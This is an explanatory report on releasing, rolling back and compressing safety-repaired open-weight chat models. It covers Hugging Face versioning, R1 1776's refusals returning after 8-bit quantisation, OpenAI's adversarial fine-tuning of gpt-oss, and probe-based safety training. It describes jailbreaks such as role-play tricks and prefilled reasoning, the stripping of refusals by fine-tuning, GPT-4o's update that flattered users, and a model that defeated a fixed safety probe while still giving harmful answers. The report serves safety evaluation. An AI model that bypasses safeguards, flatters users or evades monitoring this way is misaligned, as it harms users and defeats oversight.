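These percentages don't apply to language models, which the researchers did not test. Random noise damages every ability at once, whereas a bad repair may affect only one topic or language. A robot simulation also produces a reward after every attempt, but the makers of Wren-8B receive no such signal from other people's computers, so they would have to rely on complaints and their own tests.

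Even with a signal, a 15% threshold would be far too loose. Version 1.1 answered 8 of 200 attacks, so its safe response rate was 96%. A 15% relative drop would lower that rate to 81.6%, so a later version could answer 36 of the 200 attacks without triggering a rollback.

The company would also have to monitor more than harmful responses. In another experiment by Qin and colleagues, a safety layer reduced the robot's rule violations by at least 98% on five of six tasks, but it did so by cancelling nearly all the robot's actions. Similarly, a rollback rule based only on harmful responses would miss a model that refused every request.

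### Restoring the whole package

Restoring the old weights may not bring back the old behaviour. Alenezi treats a system's behaviour as the result of its code, data, data transformations, weights, prompt and computing environment taken together. To reproduce an old version, a developer has to fix all of them. For a downloaded chat model, the files below need to match:

- The weights and any adapter. An adapter contains changes to one particular base model, so the developer also has to record the base model's exact version.
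- The tokenizer. If the repair added or renumbered any tokens, the old weights would receive the wrong numbers for some pieces of text.
- The chat template. It may add default safety instructions to each conversation, and old weights with a new template would be a combination that nobody had tested.
- The configuration, including default sampling settings, and any program code that the model needs.

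Suppose the makers of Wren-8B restore the weights of 1.0 but keep the template of 1.1, which tells the model to refuse instructions for crimes in fiction. The resulting model might resist the role-play trick better than the original 1.0, or it might refuse the novelist's crime scenes again. The company could not tell from the safety evidence for either version.

The software that runs a model can also affect its test scores. Schröder gave the same base model 889 difficult questions about programs. It answered 12 when the server stored its working memory at high precision, and none with the server's default setting. Even this small difference can distort a close comparison. In another of Schröder's experiments, a newly trained 27-billion-weight model replaced its base after scoring higher in a test. The base's score came from an older version of the server, which had cut off some of its attempts.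 When the base was retested on the newer server, the new model no longer beat it.

A rollback can also leave behind records from the withdrawn version. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, each robot skill had a record of its best earlier reward. The researchers did not rebuild this record when they restored an older version, so a skill could be compared with a version no longer in use. For a language model, the equivalent might be a dashboard that still shows 1.1's scores after 1.0 has been restored, or an automatic test that still compares new versions with 1.1.

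Version names alone can cause failures. In one of Schröder's earlier experiments, every newly trained adapter had the same identifier, so the second generation of models could not run on the server.

### Keeping the evidence after a rollback

A company that withdraws a release will want to know why it passed the gate. To reproduce the fault and add it to the next test, the company needs the gate report, the responses that were scored and the withdrawn weights. Splinter's rollback only moves the alias, so the manifest with its gate report stays in place.

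JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing program files, has a system that works differently. It moves a package through stages such as development and testing, and each move is called a promotion. According to JFrog's *Promotion Rollback*, when a user reverses the latest promotion, the system deletes it and the evidence attached to it. The promotion stays in an audit log, crossed out, next to a new entry for the rollback.

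After a rollback, the log shows that somebody reversed a promotion, but the evidence for the promotion is gone. This may be acceptable if the promotion was a clerical mistake. But if the model turned out to be unsafe, the company would lose the misleading test results it had relied on. It could reduce the loss by exporting the evidence before the rollback or by keeping test results in a separate store that the rollback can't change.

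JFrog's system protects the files. If a promotion copied them to the next stage, the originals are still in the previous one. If it moved them, the system restores them from a protected copy that it made when the user created the package. JFrog ended development of the feature on 31 July 2026, except for critical security fixes, and plans to retire it in January 2028.

For Wren-8B, the record of a rollback should contain at least:

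- the exact versions before and after, with the digests of their files
- the time, the person who made the decision and the reason
- the complete gate reports for both versions, including failed and missing tests
- the prompts that revealed the fault, with the responses
- the places where the company had announced or distributed the withdrawn version

The company should keep the withdrawn weights in a private store even if it removes them from the public page. Schröder did not keep the raw logs of some preliminary tests and marks them as missing in the published data. Outsiders can see the recorded values but can't check them against the originals. Marking the logs as missing keeps readers from searching for them or assuming that someone has checked them.

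### How Hugging Face records versions

A Hugging Face repository is a folder of files with a history, much like a repository in Git, the system most programmers use for code. Each time the owner saves a change, the hub creates a commit, a record of the state of every file at that moment. The commit gets a 40-character identifier computed from its contents and history, so the owner can't change the files and keep the same identifier.

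A branch is a name that moves to each new commit. The default branch is "main", and anyone who requests a model without specifying a version gets the latest commit on it. A tag, such as "v1.1", is a name for a particular commit. Tags normally stay in place, but the owner can delete one and recreate it on a different commit, so only the full commit identifier reliably pins a version.

Users pin a version by giving this identifier as the "revision" when they download the model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists failing to do this among common mistakes in programs that use language models. Without a pin, the weights can change while the user's program stays the same, which is the problem with VibeThinker-3B's unrecorded starting commit. The recommended solution is to name a fixed version, save its identifier with the results, and change versions only deliberately.

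Users need to pin both an adapter and its base model to specific revisions. The adapter's configuration file names the base model and has a field for the base model's revision, but the field stays empty unless somebody fills it in. If it's left empty, a user could pin the adapter to a commit and still download a changed base model.

Hugging Face has no equivalent of Splinter's rollback command. One of two ways the makers of Wren-8B could return to 1.0 is to upload the old files again as a new commit, which preserves the full history. The files would be identical, but the new commit would have a different identifier, so safety evidence that gives only the original commit identifier would no longer appear to match. Digests of the individual files would show that they had not changed.

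Alternatively, the company could force the main branch back to the old commit. This keeps the original identifier but removes the later commits from the branch's history, so outsiders might find no sign that 1.1 was ever the current version.

Hugging Face offers a safeguard similar to Splinter's guarded alias. Developers can include in an upload the identifier of the commit they expect to replace, and the hub rejects the upload if the branch has moved in the meantime. This check is optional and doesn't depend on test results. A release program could combine it with a private gate and upload the gate report alongside the weights.

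If the company deletes the weights of 1.1 from the main branch, people can still download them from the older commit. To remove them from the hub, the company has to delete them from the history or delete the whole repository. Deleting the repository also breaks downloads for users who had pinned 1.0. Hugging Face also lets owners squash a branch, which irreversibly replaces its history with a single commit. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that open weights allow researchers to use a fixed version but don't guarantee that it will remain available, so anyone who depends on a pinned version should keep a copy.

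Many developers put new versions in a separate repository. Hugging Face recommends a separate repository for each variant of a model, which gives every variant its own address and download count. If 1.1 had its own page, nobody's copy of 1.0 would change without warning. But programs that use the old address would keep downloading the faulty version, and their owners might never see the banner that points to the repair. With a single repository, those programs receive the repair automatically, along with any new fault. A company that chooses a single repository should therefore tag every release and announce each change on the model card.

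### What version names tell users

In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues examined 52,227 language models on the hub and found 148 different naming practices. Neither the version names nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to weight files.

Ordinary software often uses semantic versioning, in which a change from 1.4 to 2.0 means that users' programs may stop working, while a change from 1.4 to 1.5 should be safe to install. Ajibode and colleagues looked for a similar distinction between major and minor model versions. Major versions had an average of 31 types of change, against 10 for minor versions. But when they sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between the two, and they concluded that developers often choose version numbers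 arbitrarily.

The models came from just 299 base models, mostly through fine-tuning and quantisation. Only 17% of the releases had a word in their names that identified the method, and 15.6% had information about the training data in their repositories.

These figures describe the hub in 2024 or earlier, and the share of unannounced changes could have risen or fallen since. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites the study's 2025 journal version, but nobody appears to have repeated the count of undocumented weight changes. Han and Takahashi's survey from January 2026 examined the training and safety information in model cards, not whether owners announce new weights.

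A version number such as 1.1 would be too vague for a repaired model, even if everyone followed the same convention. A repair may leave the file format unchanged but make the model refuse a novelist's requests, so a program would run normally while its users got worse answers. The release notes should state which behaviour the company meant to change, which other behaviours changed in testing, and whether users of the previous version should switch.

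### Who gets the restored version

OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update that flattered users was much easier than one on a hub, because users didn't have to download anything. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. By its own account, it first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

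OpenAI later explained that its tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery. A rule that treats any unmeasured check as failed would have helped only if flattery had been on the list of checks.

Hosted services can also offer fixed versions. A programmer who requests "gpt-4o" from OpenAI gets whichever version that alias currently points to, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" names a particular one. But OpenAI runs both and can retire either, whereas the makers of Wren-8B can withdraw a version only from their own page.

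Suppose they published 1.1 in the same repository as 1.0 and have now returned the main branch to 1.0.

| How someone uses Wren-8B | Effect of the rollback |
|---|---|
| Downloads the latest version from the main branch | Gets 1.0 at the next download |
| Has pinned the commit of 1.0 | None, because this user never received 1.1 |
| Has pinned the commit of 1.1 | Continues to use 1.1; a new download fails if the company has removed that commit |
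| Has pinned the tag "v1.1" | Continues to use 1.1 unless the company moves or deletes the tag |
| Runs a copy saved on a local computer | None until the user downloads the model again |
| Uses another company's hosted copy | Depends on when that company updates its files |
| Uses a re-upload or a derivative | None unless its maker replaces the files |

Even people who follow the main branch may not get the restored version at once. A server that has loaded 1.1 into memory will keep using it until someone restarts the server. A computer without an internet connection will use whichever version it saved last. Pinning protects users from a bad update, but users who pinned a faulty version stay on it until they read about the problem and change the identifier.

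The company can reach some of these people by putting a warning at the top of the model card, posting in the repository's discussion area and, if it had turned on gated access, writing to registered users. It should name the affected commit and give the digests of the faulty files, because a user with a local copy may have no other way to tell 1.1 from 1.0.

People who use re-uploads are the hardest to reach, since they may never have visited the company's page. The hobbyist who compressed Wren-8B to 4 gigabytes would have to download the restored files, convert them and publish the result again. Until then, the compressed copy is still based on version 1.1, and its users get no warning unless the hobbyist adds one.

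## R1 1776: a behaviour change lost in a compressed copy

Compressing a repaired model can bring the old fault back, even when the copy is made from the right files. Researchers found this in R1 1776, a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity, an American AI search company, published in February 2025. The smaller of its two models answered questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China when it used 16 bits per weight, but refused many of them again at 8 bits.

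Perplexity wanted the model to stop refusing political questions, not to help with anything harmful. Unlike most safety repairs, which make a model refuse more, this one had to make it refuse less. The case is therefore evidence that compression can undo a repair, but it doesn't show that compression makes dangerous requests more likely to succeed.

### What Perplexity changed

When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, DeepSeek-R1 replied that it did not know how to approach the question and offered to talk about mathematics or coding. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, got a detailed account of the protests from the model by starting its reasoning with the words "I know this". The model could already produce the facts, so the repair mainly had to make it do so when asked.

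*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the training. Human experts listed about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text on these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts. It then paired each prompt with a factual response, including reasoning in DeepSeek-R1's usual style, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs.

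The full R1 1776 has 671 billion weights. Perplexity also published a version with about 70 billion, based on Meta's Llama and distilled from the larger model, which means that the smaller model learned from the larger one's responses. Both model cards, Perplexity's *R1 1776* and Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, describe a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and model judges estimated how often a model evaded the question or gave an overly sanitised response. The second card has these scores:

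| Test | DeepSeek's 70B model | R1 1776 70B |
|---|---|---|
| China censorship (lower is better) | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 65.2 | 65.05 |

If the censorship scores are percentages, R1 1776 70B failed on about 2 prompts in 1,000. The other rows suggest that the repair barely reduced reasoning ability. This is better evidence than many model cards contain, but the card doesn't give the prompts, the share in each language, the judges' instructions or the precision at which Perplexity tested the model. Hugging Face labels the uploaded files BF16, a 16-bit format, but the test may have used a different precision.

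China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports a less favourable result from an early outside test of the free version that Perplexity hosted. In English the model handled most of the contentious topics with more nuance, but its Chinese responses had hardly changed. Its Chinese answer about Taiwan still included the claim that the island "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times".

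### How researchers searched for refused topics

Instead of using a fixed set of prompts, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, had each model produce its own list of topics to avoid, and then checked whether it really refused them. The search repeats four steps:

1. The researchers ask about a sensitive topic and write the start of the model's reasoning themselves, with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and they keep the first ten entries.
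2. They translate any Chinese entries into English and remove duplicates.
3. The model writes six requests for help with each new entry, and the researchers send these requests back to it. If it refuses at least half of the time, they count the entry as refused.
4. Each refused entry becomes a possible starting point for another round.

Finally, a language model groups the entries into topics. The third step matters because a model may list a topic as forbidden and still answer questions about it.

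The researchers first tried the search on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. The search found 30 of the 36 topics in that data according to the paper's detailed results, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly which topics it refused revealed 28, so the search had little advantage there. On DeepSeek-R1, though, this simpler method missed almost all of the Chinese political topics.

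The political part of the results covers 12 topics, including human rights, censorship and the Chinese political system.

| Model | Chinese political topics refused |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | All 12 |
| R1 1776 70B, 8-bit | 10 of the 12 |
| R1 1776 70B, 16-bit | None of the 10 that the 8-bit model refused |

When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests. The 8-bit model wrote no reasoning and replied with an apology. DeepSeek-R1 70B also skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals that the researchers examined, so the 8-bit model seems to have returned to its old behaviour. If rounding had simply made the model less competent, its answers would probably have been muddled instead.

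The latest version of the paper calls the unquantised model "robust to censorship". In an abstract submitted to a July 2025 workshop, Rager and colleagues had described it only as "claimed to be decensored".

The table records whether a model refused a topic, not how often, so a topic that a model refused three times out of six counts the same as one it refused every time. The search also counts a response as an answer even if it repeats the Chinese government's position, so the Taiwan response would not count as a refusal. The 16-bit model's result is good evidence that it would discuss these topics, but weaker evidence that its answers were unbiased.

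### Who made the 8-bit copy?

Rager and colleagues don't say who made the 8-bit copy they searched. They ran other 70-billion-weight models at 8 bits, so they may have made the copy themselves to save memory.

One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company's production API, the interface through which programmers use its models, also served a quantised (compressed) model. The researchers saw similar censorship there. Rager and colleagues describe this as temporary and report that the problem was gone by 8 April 2025. So Perplexity itself had tested one version of its model and served another, without a third party altering the files.

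Compression might explain the Chinese responses that China Media Project got in March 2025, before the fix. But its report doesn't give the precision of the free version, and that version had improved in English, whereas the 8-bit model refused in both languages. Perplexity's repair may instead have been weaker in Chinese. Running the same Chinese prompts at both precisions would help decide between these explanations.

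Perplexity's fix applied only to its own service. Hugging Face has listed 12 quantised versions of the large model and 18 of the small one. One compressed copy's card repeats Perplexity's evaluation text for the original. LM Studio's *r1 1776 distill llama 70b* is more helpful, because it names the person who compressed the model and the software release they used. Featherless' *perplexity-ai/r1-1776-distill-llama-70b* (2025) offers the model under Perplexity's name in an 8-bit format and describes it as trained to remove censorship. The copies use different compression methods, so any of them may work as intended, but Perplexity's scores can't show whether they do.

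### What rounding does to a repair

Quantisation saves memory by replacing each weight with the nearest value from a small set. R1 1776 70B takes up about 141 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, about 71 at 8 bits and about 35 at 4 bits.

In a simple method, the program finds the largest weight in a group and divides the range into equal steps. Suppose the largest weight is 1.27. With 8 bits, the program can store whole numbers from −127 to 127, so each step is 1.27/127 = 0.01. With 4 bits, it can store only −7 to 7, so each step is 1.27/7 ≈ 0.18. The table shows three other weights in the group, before and after a repair.

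| 16-bit weight | Stored with 8 bits | Stored with 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.302 → 0.304 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| 0.118 → 0.114 | 0.12 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| −0.847 → −0.872 | −0.85 → −0.87 | −0.91 → −0.91 |

With 8 bits, the first change disappears, the second more than doubles and the third shrinks a little. With 4 bits, all three disappear.

*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum post about the finding, offers the guess that the model learned to answer political questions through a mechanism so brittle that rounding errors broke it. One reply adds that if the repair moved the weights by much less than one quantization step, rounding would undo it.

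The reply oversimplifies the process. Suppose a repair adds 0.002 to every weight and rounding uses steps of 0.01. If the weights are spread evenly between steps, about four in five will round to the same value as before, and the rest will move by a full step. The average change is still 0.002, but rounding has made the repair uneven and added an error to nearly every weight. The brittleness explanation works only if the unevenness or the added errors are enough to bring the old refusals back.

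Another reply points out that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so rounding might partly restore its original state. This explanation doesn't fit the 70B model well, because that model is based on Llama.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these explanations on R1 1776. A researcher could do so by adding random errors as large as the real rounding errors to the 16-bit weights. If the refusals returned, any disturbance of that size would be enough to break the repair. If they returned only with the real rounding errors, the particular pattern of errors would matter.

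### How much quantisation changes safety results

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran this kind of experiment on three ordinary chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, Kaya sent 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to see whether the model would continue it. In the other, Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts and let the models begin their own replies. The table shows how many percentage points the share of compliant replies changed from each 16-bit original.

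| Model | 8-bit, reply already begun | 4-bit, reply already begun | 4-bit, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 are statistically clear after correction for the number of tests. The rise for Qwen2.5-3B may be larger than the table shows, because the model judge missed many harmful replies. Kaya also labelled replies without knowing which version had written them, and by those labels the rise was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The 4-bit Llama model complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

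Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size. These moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them up made it larger. For these two models, the effect therefore came from the particular rounding errors and not just their size. This somewhat supports the idea that the wrong pattern of errors could break a repair, although Kaya did not test repaired models.

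The effect also depended on the format. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format used by llama.cpp, had no clear effect on either model, but another format with the same average number of bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B comply 4.1 points more often. A general measure of quality would not have predicted these differences. With half of the real rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

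Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights each on 520 harmful instructions. They corrected the automatic scores against human labels and found that compression to 4 bits raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points on average. Refusals fell significantly in four models and rose significantly in none. The largest fall was 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B. At 8 bits, only SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate changed significantly, rising by 10.2 points.

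The tests can also show effects that aren't real. Abbas and colleagues began with a keyword-matching program, which found only a third of the refusals in a sample labelled by people. One family of models wrote refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the program didn't recognise. The sample deliberately included such cases, so the program would do better on ordinary responses. But if compression makes a model more often use a phrase that the program misses, the results will show a loss of safety that hasn't happened.

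Another problem with their 8-bit method is that it rounds some of the numbers a model calculates while it runs, and the results depend on which prompts the computer processes together. In six models, regrouping the prompts changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as compression had.

Other audits differ on the size of the effect. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), as Kaya summarises it, found that some compressed versions changed refusal by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M version changed it by more than 3. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) compared 66 compressed versions and found no method consistently the safest. Prasad and Pal (2026), according to Abbas and colleagues, found that 4-bit compression had little effect on most models and that sampling temperature had a larger one.

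Ordinary 8-bit compression therefore seems to cause little overall change in most models, which makes R1 1776 unusual. Newly trained behaviour may be lost more easily than behaviour learned earlier, or some other difference between the two versions may have contributed. Neither Kaya nor Abbas and colleagues compared models before and after a repair, so their results can't settle this.

### Testing compressed copies before release

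The makers of Wren-8B should expect people to compress it, since a 16-gigabyte model is too large for many home computers. They could test the original and compressed copies of versions 1.0 and 1.1 on the same 200 role-play requests. These results are invented.

| Harmful answers in 200 | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, with the role-play fault | 24 | 23 |
| Version 1.1, repaired | 8 | 19 |

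At 16 bits the repair prevents 16 harmful answers, but at 4 bits it prevents only 4. Version 1.0 hardly changed when the company compressed it, so the problem is that compression undid most of the repair. If compression had added 11 harmful answers to both versions, the repair would still be working, and the company would have a separate problem with the compression method.

The 4-bit copy of 1.1 fails on 9.5% of the requests, above the gate's 5% limit, so the company shouldn't publish it as a repaired model. The company could still publish the 16-bit version with a warning, since people who compress it would get a model about as safe as a compressed copy of 1.0. If compressed copies of 1.1 were clearly worse than those of 1.0, the company should hold back the 16-bit release too and change the repair.

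For each compressed copy that it plans to publish or recommend, the company should:

- make the copy with a recorded tool, version and settings, and treat it as a separate candidate
- test the original fault, its variants and similar harmless requests, in every language that the repair is meant to cover
- repeat the general tests of attacks and over-refusal, because compression can move either one in either direction
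- keep all other test conditions the same for both precisions, including the batches
- rerun the 16-bit version with the prompts in a different order, as in *SafeStart*, to measure the noise

Many individual results can change without an overall loss of safety. In Kaya's study, 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates barely moved.

The company can't test every format, and a pass in one 4-bit format isn't good evidence about another. It would do better to test the two or three formats that most people are likely to use and publish its own copies of those that pass. Downloaders would then have less reason to make their own. If none of the 4-bit copies passes, the company could repeat the repair training and check compressed versions along the way. The forum post on R1 1776 similarly advises researchers to consider using the same quantisation settings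 for fine-tuning and evaluation.

The model card should state the precision next to each score. For Wren-8B 1.1, the company could write: "We measured these results on the 16-bit files. In our 4-bit test, most of the role-play fault returned. We have not tested copies made by other people." The card should also list the compression tool and the digest of each tested file.

People who reuse the model card for their own compressed copies should label its scores as results for the 16-bit model and add either their own results or "not tested".

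## gpt-oss: testing altered versions before publishing the weights

Some people alter a published model to remove its refusals or to train it for work that its developer would not have allowed. To assess this risk, OpenAI made harmful versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. It measured what these versions could do and used the results in deciding whether to release the weights.

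In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested altered versions of gpt-oss. They altered only gpt-oss-120b, the larger and more capable of the two models OpenAI published. Although gpt-oss was a new model rather than a repaired one, outsiders can alter a repaired checkpoint just as easily.

### Why refusal scores were not enough

Developers of open-weight models commonly report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model responded safely to known jailbreaks 98% to 99% of the time. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could still answer difficult science questions about as well as before. The jailbreak score was accurate for the published weights, but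 it didn't measure how the model would behave after someone else altered it.

This kind of alteration can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an older study in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. The paper argues that the key test for an open-weight release is whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, and it would restrict access most tightly for models that fail.

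Applied strictly, that rule would restrict almost every open-weight model, since enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues assumed the safeguards would be removed and asked how much the model could then help someone cause serious harm. If a model lacks the knowledge to help much, losing its refusals does limited damage.

### The simulated attacker

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track abilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High in that area and they doubted that a limited amount of extra training would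 change this.

The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could do a lot of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for successful answers. They made one version that no longer refused requests, and trained two more to be as capable as possible, one in biology and the other in cybersecurity.

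They compared these versions with two kinds of model:

- OpenAI o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If an altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too.
- DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. If these were about as capable, publishing gpt-oss would add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

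The comparison with other open models mattered more than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could not effectively intervene after publishing the weights.

### What the altered versions could do

The four main biology tests mostly used harmless questions about laboratory work as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The table compares the altered models with human experts.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
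|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological risks | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below |

The published version scored about zero on the written answers because it refused to give them. So much of the apparent gain from the training came from removing refusals, though the model's knowledge and use of the web also improved.

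Wallace and colleagues found that the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 ranks first on the last three tests in the table. The one-point difference could easily be noise, but the two documents also describe different checkpoints. The model card uses the release version, which people downloaded, while Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final one. They say the two had similar capabilities, which is probably true.

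The biology version was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on practical know-how, and its differences from all three other models on the written answers were within the noise. It was clearly better only on the unpublished procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered versions scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

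Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival models, so the comparison was unequal. Fine-tuning could probably have made those models more capable too, so the true lead of gpt-oss was probably smaller than measured. A smaller lead supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little, but the test didn't measure how dangerous the existing models could become.

In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds hidden text by exploiting a deliberately flawed program. The altered model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error, and still scored about 3 points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without help. The altered model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, mishandling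 tools or stopping too soon.

The model solved more challenges when it had more attempts, but the improvement was slow. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They expect that needing so many attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not a well-funded one searching a private copy of some software for flaws.

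OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned by filtering out some hazardous material before training and roughly halving several sets of biology data. To test the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues report that other filtering methods have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, so the details of the method seem to matter. They also suggest that removing a whole field of knowledge lasts longer than filtering for simple behaviour such as refusal. Filtering would therefore do little for a fault like Wren-8B's, and it would require the company to retrain the model from the beginning.

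### Outside review and the decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also asked for comments from the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It gave them an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session with the researchers.

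The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they considered urgent. It added the test on unpublished lab procedures, because a model might have seen the answers to the older test online. It also gave the biology version more training in finding such errors, and tried a stronger set-up for the cybersecurity version.

One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI did not adopt was to use a stronger set-up in every test, letting the model make several attempts and use the best. OpenAI expected little benefit, and it may have been right, because similar methods added no more than four percentage points in the cybersecurity tests. But the stronger set-up could have shown the model to be more capable, and using it in every test would have given firmer evidence than OpenAI's expectation.

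The review improved the method, but the reviewers did not repeat the test themselves. OpenAI trained the altered versions, ran most of the comparisons and made the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues kept the altered weights private and described the training only in outline to avoid giving attackers a guide. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents other researchers from checking the scores.

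### Stronger attempts and a rising baseline

Published weights stay available, so an attacker who fails this year can try again next year with better methods. OpenAI's result can therefore show only that one well-funded attempt fell short. The model card describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues list some ways a later attempt could do better, including more training data, better tools and further training on the kind of documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

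The test probably overstated what most people could achieve in 2025. Few attackers had training software as good as OpenAI's, and the researchers thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data. To allow for later progress, a developer can choose a wide margin before the test and require altered versions to stay at least that far below the danger threshold. Repeating the test after publication would show whether the margin was large enough, but if it wasn't, the developer could only warn people.

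The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model. Ten developers in a row could follow the rule, and the tenth model could score 30 points above the original best model. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider total risk as well as added risk.

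The baseline rose while OpenAI was testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, too late for SecureBio's analysis. OpenAI found that they were about as capable in biology as the altered gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss now added less to what was already available.

It makes sense to consider existing models, since an attacker can use them, but a promotion gate also needs a fixed limit that doesn't change when a competitor publishes a model. OpenAI's High threshold was such a limit. Its comparison with other models was less precise, because Wallace and colleagues don't give a number for how large an advance would have been too large.

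### Safety that harmless fine-tuning removed

Many people fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, such as answering customers' questions or writing in a certain style. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes an experiment on whether newly added safety survives this kind of training.

The researchers, based in Zurich and Tübingen, began with a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its refusals. They tried to make it safe again without showing it any examples of refusal. Instead they used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers as it writes and score whether the text is harmful. The simplest probe calculates

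z = w · h + b

where h is the list of internal numbers at one token, and the probe learns w and b from labelled examples. A score above zero means "harmful". During training, each token adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + z)

A token with z = 0.5 adds 1.5 to the penalty, one with z = −0.4 adds 0.6, and one with z = −1 or lower adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the internal numbers towards the harmless side. A second penalty keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were.

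When the researchers left the probe unchanged, the penalty fell to zero but the model kept giving harmful answers. Its activations had only shifted to the other side of the probe's dividing line. Refitting the probe after every update worked much better. The versions the researchers chose for further tests retained at least 95% of their score on three capability benchmarks and refused at most 6% of harmless requests.

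However, these versions rarely refused anything. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish. Many other harmful requests produced garbled text. A pre-release test that measured only harmful answers and over-refusal would have missed these problems.

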